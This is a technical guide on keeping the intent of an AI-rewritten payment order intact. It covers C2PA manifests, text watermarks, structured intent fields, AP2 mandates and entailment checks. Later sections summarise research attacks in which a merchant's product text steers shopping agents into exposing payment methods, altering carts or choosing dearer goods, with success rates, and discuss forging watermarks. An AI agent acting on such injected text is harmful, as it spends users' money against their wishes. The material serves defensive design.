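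**HTML.** A web page can contain the manifest in a `script` element or point to it with a `link` element. C2PA prefers the link. writerslogic's *c2pa-html 0.1.0* explains that with a link, the hash covers the whole page, including the link itself, so nobody can redirect it to another manifest unnoticed. With either element, the hash will no longer match if a publishing system changes even the page's quotation marks or spacing.

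### Following the Delta message

The notes app puts its manifest in invisible characters after the manager's third line. The table shows what a C2PA validator, the program that checks manifests, would report after various things happen to the message.

| What happens | Validator's report | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the whole message. | Valid signature, trusted signer, matching hash (`assertion.dataHash.match`) | These are the exact lines the notes app signed. |
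| Someone copies only line 3 and the invisible characters after it. | The hash does not match (`assertion.dataHash.mismatch`). | This is not the full text the app signed. |
| Someone copies only line 1. | No manifest | Nothing |
| Someone retypes all three lines correctly. | No manifest | Nothing, although the words are right |
| An AI tool that ignores C2PA returns the short version. | No manifest | Nothing, although Priya's condition is gone |
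| An AI tool returns the short version and records the original as an ingredient. | Valid signature, trusted signer, matching hash, intact ingredient manifest (`ingredient.manifest.validated`) | The tool signed this version and linked it to a signed source. |

A careful retyping and a harmful paraphrase both produce a report of a missing manifest, so payment software has to hold any order without one, even though some of those orders will be accurate.

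Honest copying can also cause validation failures. If the manager pastes Priya's signed confirmation below the signed order, the text contains two manifests, and the validator reports `manifest.text.multipleWrappers`. If a program cuts off some of the invisible characters, it reports `manifest.text.corruptedWrapper`.

The last row of the table is the most dangerous because a message telling the recipient to pay without waiting for Priya passes every check. C2PA's validator checks that the record is well formed, belongs to the content and has not been tampered with, but not whether a paraphrase preserved the meaning.

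An ingredient doesn't automatically give the recipient the original text either. The notes app's manifest contains a hash of the three lines but not the lines themselves, so the AI tool has to embed them as data in its own manifest. Linking to them is less reliable because validators don't normally fetch externally stored data.

Even when the lines are embedded, a standard validator checks content hashes only for the active manifest, so the channel's own code should hash the lines and compare the result with the hash in the notes app's manifest. Otherwise the tool could embed a false "original" that never mentioned Priya.

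A tool that adds an ingredient must validate it first and record the result. If the manager's lines had no manifest, the result is `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, which C2PA classes as information rather than a failure. Payment software that checks only for failures would miss it, so the owner should add a rule to hold orders with that result.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how to record more about the AI's work. A tool can list the user's prompt as an ingredient, state the level of human oversight and mark which paragraphs the AI changed. A recorded prompt such as "Shorten this for the payments team" would help someone investigate what went wrong. Marking changed passages helps less when the AI drops a condition, since the new text has no passage to mark.

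### The Unicode objection

C2PA's plain-text method uses variation selectors to encode arbitrary data, which is not their intended purpose in Unicode. The Unicode Standard defines which combinations of a character and a selector are allowed. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the Unicode Technical Committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that the characters are valid but that C2PA's use of them does not conform to the standard.

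They acknowledge some uncertainty about this, since the part of the standard with the detailed rules doesn't explicitly mention conformance, and they ask whether the standard is clear enough.

The committee had already considered a separate proposal for two invisible characters that would declare AI use. Its reviewers thought such information belonged in a higher layer, such as HTML, and warned that invisible control characters can disrupt text search and display. Unicode has abandoned or deprecated several similar schemes, including one for language tags. But Constable and Hadley concede that these points would probably not be an adequate answer to C2PA, whose design is unlikely to affect search or display. They made no formal proposal, but asked whether the two organisations should work together more closely.

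Version 2.4 of C2PA's specification still includes the method. For a channel owner, the risk is that a program along the way may delete the invisible characters as clutter or as a security precaution. If the order can be sent as a file or a web page, one of the other two methods avoids that problem.

### How far to rely on it

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Microsoft study that concentrates on images, audio and video. The study sets text aside because signed metadata works for text only in limited cases, such as Office documents and PDF files, and because text watermarks produce many errors, especially in short texts and after paraphrasing.

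The first reason is partly out of date, because C2PA added support for plain text in December 2025, a month before the study appeared. The second is a bigger obstacle. For other media, the study recommends pairing a manifest with a watermark, so that software can use the watermark to recover a removed manifest. A three-line payment order is too short for this to work reliably.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is more critical of C2PA in general and advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. A payment order needs similar caution. A manifest can add useful history to the order, but the payment software should also require the manager's own signature.

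### The EU's marking duty

Constable and Hadley suggest that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act may be one reason for the urgency behind C2PA's plain-text method. The article requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. It separately requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This disclosure duty would not apply to a private payment order.

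The marking duty has an exception for standard editing assistance and for changes that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A spelling correction would normally qualify. A summary that removes Priya's condition changes the meaning, but the system can't take that into account when applying the exception unless something detects the change.

When Constable and Hadley wrote their paper in January 2026, the duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on the market until February 2027. They expected Microsoft to argue that plain text should be exempt from enforcement, and the EU's AI Office was still working on a code of practice. Because these points were still open, a provider should take its deadline and marking method from the amended Act and the final code.

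Even with a legally sufficient mark, the recipient may not know whether the AI preserved the sender's meaning. The faithful and harmful paraphrases of the Delta message both come from an AI, so both could have the same mark.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Watermarking software uses a secret key and some of the preceding text to divide the tokens into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the green ones more likely. A detector with the same key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. About half the tokens in ordinary text should be green, and watermarked text has a higher share.

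Most watermarks are designed to survive editing, so someone can change a message's meaning without removing its watermark. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. If a model writes a long message and someone changes 5,000 euros to 50,000, nearly all the green tokens remain, and the detector still attributes the message to the model.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, address this with a scheme called Cocktail. It puts two signals into every token:

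- The robust signal depends on only one preceding token, so changing a word disturbs the signal at that word and just after it.
- The fragile signal depends on all the preceding text, so changing a word disturbs the signal from there to the end.

The software adjusts the probabilities in rounds. If p(x) is a token's probability before a round, its new probability is:

p′(x) = (1 + g(x) − q) · p(x)

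Here g(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and q is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the model has written "Pay only" and can continue with "after" (probability 0.6) or "once" (0.4). If only "once" is green, q is 0.4, so "once" rises to 0.64 and "after" falls to 0.36. If only "after" is green, "once" falls to 0.16. If both are green or both are red, nothing changes. These four cases are equally likely, so the average probability of "once" is still 0.4. The watermark therefore makes some words more likely in any given sentence without favouring any word in the long run.

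Cocktail applies 30 such rounds to each token and divides them between the two signals. The detector then calculates a score for each signal:

z = (N − n/2) / √(n/4)

N is the number of green results, and n is the number of results checked, which equals the number of tokens times the number of rounds for that signal. Unmarked text scores around zero. The two scores together give one of three outcomes.

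| Robust score | Fragile score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Intact |
| High | Low | Tampered |
| Low | Either | No watermark |

Before computing either signal, the software removes invisible characters, ignores capitalization and extra spaces, and replaces lookalike letters from other alphabets, so that changes readers can't see don't cause false alarms. When Feng and colleagues replaced 30 percent of eligible letters with lookalikes, the full scheme still attributed every text to its model, while a version without the clean-up attributed only 33.6 percent. Because the clean-up removes invisible characters, a C2PA manifest embedded in them shouldn't set off the tamper signal.

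### How well the two signals work

Feng and colleagues generated 500 texts in each of four settings, using two small models and two sets of prompts. Cocktail attributed at least 99.7 percent of unedited texts to the model that generated them. With the false alarm rate set at 1 percent, it detected 89.5 to 100 percent of tampered texts, while none of four existing watermarks detected more than 23.1 percent.

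Attribution was less reliable after heavier rewriting. Cocktail recognised 79 to 92 percent of texts after an AI paraphrase, and 84 to 97 percent after translation into French and back. Giving more rounds to the robust signal generally improved recognition but weakened tamper detection. In one setting, changing the split from equal to four to one raised recognition after a paraphrase from 82.0 to 92.4 percent and lowered detection of one kind of tampering from 99.4 to 97.2 percent.

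These results don't transfer well to the Delta message. The detector scored up to 300 tokens, and the manager's three lines have about 35. For a signal of the same strength, the score grows with the square root of the length, so the message would score about a third as high as a 300-token text. Names and amounts weaken the signal further, because a model that has to write "5,000" can't choose another word.

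The edits in the test were also larger than a fraudster would need. The researchers replaced 5 or 10 percent of the tokens, or had a model reverse a text's sentiment by changing 5 to 30 percent of the words. Changing one amount in a 300-token message alters a smaller share. Such a change would still disturb most of the fragile signal if it came early, but little of it near the end. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest scoring the final part of a text separately.

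An ordinary digital signature inside the watermark can fail even when the text is unaltered, as an earlier scheme called Bileve shows. Bileve signs the numbers that a model uses for its tokens rather than the text people see. When the detector divides the finished text into tokens again, some boundaries can shift, changing the numbers. In Feng and colleagues' test, verification failed on 91.1 percent of unaltered texts, but it succeeded on every text when they supplied the stored token numbers.

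### Forged watermarks

Someone who collects enough of a model's output may be able to work out parts of its green lists and imitate the watermark. Cocktail's robust signal is vulnerable to this because it depends on so little text. Feng and colleagues argue that the fragile signal is much harder to imitate, so a forgery should be classified as "tampered" rather than "intact".

Lin, Shahabi and Song's unforgeable watermarks offer a stronger, cryptographic guarantee. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly create a text that passes the detector unless it is close to something the model wrote. The detector can also recover the model's original output from an edited text. If someone changed a limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros, the recovered text would show the old figure.

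The guarantee covers only substitutions, not free paraphrase, which also adds, removes and reorders words. The detector recovers only what the model wrote, so if the model had already left out Priya, the recovered text would leave her out too.

### Why a watermark can't show what the sender meant

Suppose the manager types the three lines by hand and a watermarking AI shortens them. Suppose also, generously, that the message is long enough for the detector to work. The detector returns "intact" for the short version because the text is exactly what the model wrote. The manager then notices that the short version omits "after Priya confirms delivery" and adds it. The detector may now return "tampered", even though the edit corrected the AI's mistake.

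Cocktail correctly detects in both cases whether the text has changed since the model generated it. The manager's typed lines have no watermark, so the detector can't compare the text with them.

A watermark also does little to identify the sender, because many people can use the same model. If an impostor asks the manager's usual AI assistant to write a payment order, the order will carry the same watermark as one the manager requested. Checking the watermark requires the secret key, so the recipient may have to send a confidential order to the AI provider to learn which model wrote it.

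### The six distortions

In the C2PA column, the AI tool embeds the manager's signed lines as an ingredient. In the watermark column, the AI's output is long enough for a detector to score, although the Delta message is too short.

| Distortion | C2PA manifest with the original embedded | Cocktail watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Passes if the AI dropped it, but the recipient can compare the two texts. Fails if someone deleted it after the tool signed. | "Intact" if the AI dropped it. Probably "tampered" if someone deleted it later. |
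| Changed value | The same. | The same, though a single late change may escape detection. |
| Changed force | The same, if the person comparing notices the softer wording. | The same as for a changed value. |
| Added instruction | The same as for a dropped condition. | "Intact" if the AI added it. A new last line from someone else may also escape, because the signal before it is undisturbed. |
| False sender | Detectable only if the manager has a personal certificate. | Not detectable. |
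| Wrong reading made before signing | Passes, unless someone compares it with the sentences the manager approved. | "Intact", if the misreading is the AI's own text. |

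## Stating intent in fields that code can check

Structured intent fields are named slots that hold a message's goal, limits, conditions and prohibitions separately from its prose, so ordinary code can check a proposed payment against them. Without these fields, software that pays invoices has to work out from a payment order's wording whether Priya must confirm delivery first, even if the order has a valid signature and a complete record of its edits.

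### The Delta message as fields

The table assumes that the manager signed the order on Tuesday 8 December 2026 and made it valid for ten days.

| Field | Value | Word-for-word source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay Delta's invoice | "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros." |
| Limit | At most 5,000 euros | "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros." |
| Condition | Priya has confirmed delivery | "Pay only after Priya confirms delivery." |
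| Prohibition | No payment before she confirms | "Pay only after Priya confirms delivery." |
| Fallback | If she hasn't confirmed by the end of Friday 11 December, ask before paying | "If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first." |
| Authority | Only the manager can release the payment after that | "If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first." |
| Expiry | 18 December 2026 | None; the date comes from the signed record |

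Chen and colleagues use quotations in the same way in their requirement lists. Each item pairs a quotation with a predicate, a condition that code can evaluate as true or false. Code searches the user's request for each quotation and drops any item whose quotation it can't find. For example, an AI that adds a field for a new bank account has no sentence from the manager to quote.

An AI can quote the manager accurately and still fill in a field wrongly. For example, it could quote "by Friday" to support a payment deadline, and the search would find those words in the manager's text. Quoting the whole sentence makes the mistake easier for a person to see, because "If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first" sets no deadline for paying. Code can also list the sentences that no field quotes. If line 2 is on that list, the fields have probably left Priya out.

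Filling in fields also exposes gaps in the prose. The manager didn't give an invoice number, specify whether Friday ends at five o'clock or at midnight, or say whether to part-pay an invoice above the limit. Code needs all three answers, and the manager should give them before signing.

### From fields to predicates

The central rule is that payment implies confirmation and an amount of at most 5,000 euros:

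`payment ⇒ (confirmed AND amount ≤ 5,000)`

The arrow means "only if". The rule is false only when a payment happens and at least one of the two requirements is not met.

| Invoice | Priya | What the agent does | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 euros | Has confirmed | Pays 4,200 | True |
| 4,200 euros | Hasn't answered | Pays 4,200 | False |
| 6,000 euros | Has confirmed | Pays 6,000 | False |
| 4,200 euros | Has confirmed | Nothing | True |

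In the last row, Delta should have its money, but an agent that never pays anyone satisfies the rule. The fields therefore need predicates for duties as well as for limits. The fallback also changes the rule about Priya, since the manager can release the payment after Friday. A fuller version has four predicates:

- `payment ⇒ amount ≤ 5,000`
- `payment ⇒ (confirmed by Friday OR manager approved after Friday)`
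- `not confirmed by Friday ⇒ agent asks the manager`
- `(confirmed by Friday AND invoice ≤ 5,000) ⇒ payment by 18 December`

Code checks the first two before a payment and can block it. It checks the last two when a deadline passes, and can only warn the manager that something hasn't happened.

The second predicate determines how to handle a late confirmation, which the prose leaves open. If Priya confirms on Monday 14 December, the agent still has to ask the manager, because Friday has passed. A manager who wanted a late confirmation to be enough would need a different predicate.

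Predicates can also give wrong results if the facts that code feeds into them are wrong. The software should read the value of `confirmed` from a record that only Priya can write, and Delta's bank account from the company's supplier register. A further predicate should require that the payment goes to that account. If a fact is missing, the software should treat the requirement as unmet and hold the payment.

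### What doesn't fit into a field

The "please" in line 1 can be dropped without harm, but tone sometimes carries information. If the manager had written "For the third time, please pay Delta", a colleague would understand that the supplier is probably annoyed and that it is better to pay today than next week. A manager who underlines "only" shows which mistake would be worst. A field can record that line 2 is mandatory, but the code treats all mandatory fields as equally important.

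Priorities tend to show up only when two wishes conflict. Suppose Priya is ill and Delta threatens to stop all supplies on Thursday. The three lines don't indicate whether the manager cares more about the supplies than about the confirmation.

Purpose is even harder to capture in a field, because people often leave it unstated. The manager presumably wants to avoid paying for goods that haven't arrived. If Priya confirms delivery but adds that half the boxes were empty, `confirmed` is true and the code allows the payment, although a person who understood the purpose would stop it.

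The prose should therefore stay attached to the fields. The channel can also offer a free-text field where the sender states the purpose. Code doesn't evaluate this text, but people and AI agents can read it. An agent may treat it as a reason to stop and ask, but never as a reason to raise a limit or skip a condition. Otherwise an agent could take a sentence about keeping Delta happy as permission to override the other fields.

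### Message types in earlier agent languages

Long before language models, software researchers separated what a message does from what it is about. In the early 1990s, a US research programme developed KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, in which every message between programs has a type such as "tell", "ask-one" or "achieve". Later in the decade, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published its Agent Communication Language, FIPA ACL, with types such as "inform", "request" and "refuse".

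A sender can use FIPA's "request-when" type to ask the recipient to act once a stated condition becomes true, which suits line 2 of the Delta message. With an explicit type, an intermediary would have to change both the wording and the type to soften an order into advice, and code can detect the changed type by comparing it with the one in the signed original.

A message type alone doesn't limit an amount, so the details had to go in the message's content, in a language both programs understood. FIPA also defined its types partly by what the sender believes and intends, which no other program can inspect. The Delta predicates avoid this problem because they refer to recorded events, such as a payment or an entry by Priya.

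### Who fills in the fields

If the manager fills in a form, no model can misread the order. But filling in a form takes longer than writing three lines of text, and someone has to design a form for every kind of order. An intermediary could instead extract the fields from the signed text later. That takes no effort from the manager, but the manager never sees the result, and the extraction is one more AI rewrite that can go wrong.

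For payment orders, a sensible compromise is to let the manager's own assistant draft the fields and show them beside the three lines for approval. The signature should then cover both the fields and the lines. If the text gives no value for a required field, the assistant should ask for one instead of guessing.

The owner also has to decide how fixed the set of fields is. A small fixed set is easy to test, but some orders won't fit it. If the form has slots for a limit and a deadline but none for a condition, the assistant has to drop the requirement for Priya's approval or put it under "notes", where the code ignores it. If the AI can invent field names, one order might contain `approval_by` and the next `needs_ok_from`, and the payment software would recognize neither. A fixed core with registered extensions avoids both problems, as long as the software blocks payment when an order contains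 a type it doesn't recognize.

A structured format doesn't by itself guarantee that a sender's restrictions will be preserved. In one study that Chen and colleagues review, typed JSON didn't reliably preserve restrictions on private data better than free text. Stating the restrictions explicitly reduced leaks, but the leaks returned when the list of permitted uses was corrupted.

### When prose and fields disagree

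Suppose the manager's prose gives a limit of 5,000 euros but the field contains 50,000. Code that follows the field can act at once, but it will pay an invoice for 30,000. Giving the prose priority means something has to interpret it, which the fields were supposed to make unnecessary.

A third rule is to apply the stricter version. This works when the two versions give different upper limits, but it can't resolve every disagreement. If the payee is Delta in the prose and Dalton in the goal field, neither is stricter.

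For payments, the safest rule is to stop the order whenever there is a disagreement, until the manager resolves it. This will hold up some harmless orders, for example when a field contains 500 because somebody left out a zero. Companies that exchange orders should also agree in advance which version counts in a dispute, because they may discover the disagreement only after the money has gone.

### AP2: mandates for agent payments

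Intent fields are most developed in agent payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what a user has authorised an agent to do.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks it before releasing anything the agent can pay with. Either mandate can be open, stating constraints on a purchase that doesn't exist yet, or closed, approving a specific purchase.

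A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. If the user wants the agent to act alone, the process runs like this:

1. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and drafts open mandates.
2. The trusted surface, a screen that no language model may run, displays the drafts. The user approves them there, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
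3. The user leaves. The agent finds a purchase, and the merchant signs its details.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed details, so nobody can move the payment to a different purchase.
5. The merchant and the credential provider each check the closed mandate against the open one. If it breaks a constraint, they return a signed receipt with an error.

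All of this checking has to happen in deterministic code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model for the job, because text that a model reads can change what it does. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent this problem, called prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

Step 1 has no such protection. The specification leaves how the agent determines the user's task "outside of the scope". But the overview of AP2 requires an agent that will act alone to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. That read-back on the trusted surface is the user's main chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood.

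### The Delta message in AP2

AP2 is designed for shopping, so Delta would have to present its invoice as a signed checkout. The manager's fields would then only partly fit the listed constraints.

| Part of the message | AP2 constraint | What code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | `payment.allowed_payees` | The payee is on the list. |
| The goods on the invoice | `checkout.line_items` | The items and quantities match. |
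| Up to 5,000 euros | `payment.amount_range`, maximum 500000 | The amount, in cents, is within the range. |
| Priya's confirmation | None | Nothing |
| "Ask me first" | None | Nothing, though a company checking the mandate can return `unresolved_constraint`, which brings the user back to approve the purchase. |

Another constraint, `payment.execution_date`, has an earliest and a latest date. An agent looking for somewhere to put Friday might enter it as the latest date, which would turn the manager's checkpoint into a payment deadline, the same mistake as in the shortened message.

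Developers can add new constraint types. Each needs a unique name, a schema and an algorithm for evaluating it. A type for Priya could name her, the order and the deadline, and its algorithm could look for her signed confirmation. The constraint belongs in the Payment Mandate because Delta, which has an interest in being paid, would be responsible for checking it if it were in the Checkout Mandate.

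Units can also cause errors. The documentation defines the amount range in whole cents, but its short example has a maximum of 100.50, in dollars. The example for the separate total budget constraint is 1000.00. A developer who copies the 500000 from the amount range, where it means 5,000 euros, into the total budget could authorise half a million euros. The trusted surface should therefore display the limit as the checking code will interpret it, not as the agent described it.

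### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to prove afterwards, to anyone involved, what a user authorised. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a single record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions, and the agent's dealings with the merchant.

The authority in such a record passes from the card issuer to the user and then to the agent. In AP2's documentation, the issuer gives the user a credential tied to a key. The user's device signs the open mandates with that key and names the agent's key in them. The agent then signs the final purchase. A bank that trusts the issuer can trace the signatures from the purchase back to the cardholder without trusting the agent.

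According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, AP2 defines how the parties create and share a user's intent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The intent statements in Verifiable Intent contain constraints, the scope of the agent's authority and rules for delegation. Verifiable Intent can also work with protocols other than AP2.

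Both use selective disclosure, which, like a redactable signature, lets the holder hide parts of a signed record. If the manager has approved five suppliers, Delta can see that it is on the list without learning who the other four are. This is safe in AP2 because the merchant must be among the names the agent reveals, so hiding names can only narrow the agent's permission. The designer of a new constraint for Priya would have to make it visible in every case. If the agent could hide it, the wallet might not detect that a confirmation was necessary.

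A good record doesn't necessarily prevent a bad purchase. According to the full headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), AP2 is no help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve. Fourez argues that Verifiable Intent can also help before the purchase, because a merchant can look at the record and decide whether to ask for another confirmation; this depends on the merchant wanting to ask.

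### Standardisation and adoption

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for agent-initiated commerce, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. According to its release, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments working group. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* states that the group will evaluate and further develop both contributions, so the details above may change.

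Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, with an average purchase of over 200 dollars, and that 10 million people in the US downloaded the app in 40 days. These figures don't show that anyone uses AP2. When Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed the protocol in August for *Beyond the Mandate*, they found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

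EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, is also developing a framework for sharing what a consumer authorised an agent to do (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because probably none will.

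This is a reason for the owner of a payment channel to keep the manager's fields in a neutral format and use ordinary code to translate them into AP2 or a rival protocol. A language model shouldn't do the translation because it could misread the fields, just as it could misread the prose.

### Valid signatures on purchases nobody intended

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early analysis of AP2, pointed out that mandates protect what an agent executes but not how it makes decisions while building the mandate. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured how much damage this gap allows in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They ran AP2's unmodified sample software, let a dishonest merchant control its own product descriptions, and tried three attacks on the Gemini Flash-Lite models associated with the samples.

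| Effect of the merchant's text | Success rate | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up another customer's payment methods. | 90% | The agent gets a single-use token tied to the current session and can't name a customer. |
| The signed cart differs from what the user saw. | 56% | Code compares the cart with a saved copy of the listing. |
| The agent picks a dearer product because of a false claim, for example about stock. | 73.3% | The user has to confirm the extra spending. |

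These rates are near the upper end of what a merchant could expect, because the researchers had refined the wording over several rounds against undefended models. In the first round, the first attack succeeded only 32 percent of the time. Also, the last figure counts recommendations, not completed payments.

The third attack is the most troubling because it contains no instruction that a filter could catch. The merchant makes a false claim, and the agent makes a bad choice based on it. Across 17 Google models, the attack succeeded between 23.3 and 73.3 percent of the time, and more capable models were not reliably safer. It succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 1.2 percent of cases. That model often resisted by checking the claim with the merchant or declining to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Models can therefore learn to resist the attack, but a merchant or wallet provider can't choose which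 model a customer's agent runs on.

The results also depended on how the false claim was delivered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when the assistant found it on a web page.

In the Delta case, the invoice could contain such a claim. A line stating that the goods arrived on Tuesday is not an instruction, but an agent might accept it as confirmation. The line has no effect if code reads `confirmed` only from Priya's own record.

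### What the constraints stopped

AP2's documentation argues that the constraints strictly limit the damage even if an agent chooses badly, but they can do so only if someone fills them in. The sample agent for purchases with the user present left the list of constraints empty, and the software treats an empty list as one that nothing can violate.

Louck and colleagues then applied AP2's own constraint checks to the outcomes of successful attacks on 27 models:

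- A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker.
- A price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices.
- The same ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

The extra items show why each requirement needs its own field. A limit on the amount can't detect a wrong product, just as the manager's 5,000-euro limit can't detect that Priya never confirmed. With the limit alone, the manager could still lose the full 5,000 euros the order put at risk.

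Their own defence, A-VIP, adds the checks in the table. Comparing the cart with the listing raised no false alarms, but it accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false product claims, because each contained a genuine product at its displayed price. The rule about extra spending flagged all 68, but it also interrupted legitimate purchases. Of 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation for all 16 that stated no budget and none of the 8 that did.

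A budget therefore saves the user some interruptions, but it has a weakness that the paper plays down. If the rule treats any purchase within the budget as approved, a merchant can steer the agent from a 3,000-euro product to a 4,900-euro one under a 5,000-euro budget, and the user gets no warning. The rule also depends on people reading the question before they click yes, and it gives no warning if the promoted product costs no more than the alternative.

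### Threats before the signature

Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2, in five families. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system. They assumed that the operator has no defences, so the ratings are better for deciding what to fix first than for estimating how often attacks will succeed.

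Their main finding is that AP2 protects a mandate after signing but not the material that shapes it beforehand, such as product catalogues, results from software tools and messages from other agents. Three of the threats could each ruin the Delta order even though every signature is valid:

- The agent fills in a missing constraint itself instead of asking the user.
- The summary on the screen differs from the fields that the user signs.
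- The screen shows one value, and the company checking the mandate later receives another.

In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most 50 dollars. According to the merchant's terms, the purchase may need authorisation for up to 80 dollars, and the merchant's price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 without naming a payee. The agent copies the range into the mandate and leaves out any restriction on the payee. Another part of the agent should catch such differences, but a faulty software update makes it accept justifications for them. The user approves the higher limit, which is described as headroom, and pays 80 dollars. Every signature in the attack is genuine. The attack requires both the faulty update and a merchant who controls the price tool, so it is less likely than a simple misreading.

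Aviv and colleagues propose defences for this case that would suit any channel with intent fields. Ordinary code, not a model's prompt, should decide when to go back to the user. Text from a merchant may report a price but may never raise a limit or remove a restriction. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, flag when the payee is unrestricted, and sign only the bytes it displayed.

If the assistant had lost line 2 of the Delta message, the screen would then have to show "Condition: none". A manager is more likely to notice those two words than a missing sentence.

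### The six distortions

The first column of results covers the case where the manager has approved all the Delta fields and signed them together with the prose, and code checks the fields before paying. The second covers an AP2 mandate that has the right payee and limit but uses only the constraint types listed in version 0.2.

| Distortion | All Delta fields | AP2's listed constraints |
|---|---|---|
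| Dropped condition | The AI's prose can omit Priya, but the payment waits for her anyway. | The payment goes through, because no listed type covers her confirmation. |
| Changed value | Code blocks an invoice for 30,000 euros. | The same. |
| Changed force | Softer wording has no effect on the field. | The limit still binds the agent, but line 2 has no field to protect it. |
| Added instruction | Code blocks the new bank account if a field ties the payment to the supplier register. | Code blocks an unlisted payee. A new account in Delta's own name may pass, since the payee entry has no account number. |
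| False sender | The fields don't help, but the check of the manager's signature fails. | The check of the user's signature fails. |
| Wrong reading made before signing | The manager can catch it by comparing each value with its quotation. Otherwise code enforces the wrong value. | The manager can catch it on the trusted surface, but a mandate contains no quotations to compare. |

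## Checking the received instruction automatically

Many orders arrive as AI-written prose alongside a signed original, with no fields that the manager has approved. The recipient's software then has to compare the meanings of the two texts.

### Code, entailment models and model judges

Code can check a predicate such as "amount is at most 5,000" in microseconds and always gets the same answer, but a person or a program first has to turn the instruction's sentences into predicates.

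An entailment model takes two passages of ordinary prose and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Software that compares an original with a rewrite has to run the model in both directions, because many dangerous changes pass the check in one direction. For example, if a rewrite changes the manager's payment limit from 5,000 euros to 50,000, the original limit implies the altered one, because any payment of at most 5,000 euros is also at most 50,000. The altered limit doesn't imply the original, because a payment of 30,000 euros satisfies only the altered limit.

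| Rewrite of the Delta message | Does the original imply the rewrite? | Does the rewrite imply the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Yes | Yes |
| Limit raised to 50,000 euros | Yes | No |
| Limit lowered to 500 euros | No | Yes |
| Priya's condition deleted | Yes | No |
| New payment deadline added | No | Yes |

A common way to check a summary is to ask whether the source supports everything in it. This check, shown in the middle column, would catch neither the higher limit nor the missing condition.

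The table's answers are logically correct for sentences phrased as rules that a payment must satisfy. They reverse if the limit is phrased as a permission, since permission to pay up to 5,000 euros doesn't imply permission to pay up to 50,000. An entailment model also only estimates these answers from patterns in its training data. Code should therefore compare the amounts and dates, leaving the model to judge the wording around them.

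A general language model can act as a judge when given both texts and a question, such as whether the second preserves every instruction in the first. It handles almost any wording and can explain its answer, but it costs more to run, and its accuracy depends heavily on the question.

### Comparing claim by claim

A verdict on the whole message doesn't tell the recipient what to ask the manager. Software can instead list the claims in the original, look for each one in the rewrite, and then look for claims that appear only in the rewrite. The table does this for the short version, "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday", and for this one:

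> Please settle Delta's bill, up to 50,000 euros, ideally after hearing from Priya. If she hasn't confirmed by Friday, ask me first.

| Claim | Short version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Delta's invoice. | Kept | Kept |
| Pay at most 5,000 euros. | Kept | Changed to 50,000 |
| Don't pay before Priya confirms delivery. | Dropped | Changed from an order to advice |
| If she hasn't confirmed by Friday, ask the manager first. | Dropped | Kept |
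| Pay by Friday. | Added | Absent, as in the original |

Another checker might mark the Friday claim in the short version as changed instead of dropped. This difference doesn't matter in practice as long as the checker doesn't mark the claim as kept.

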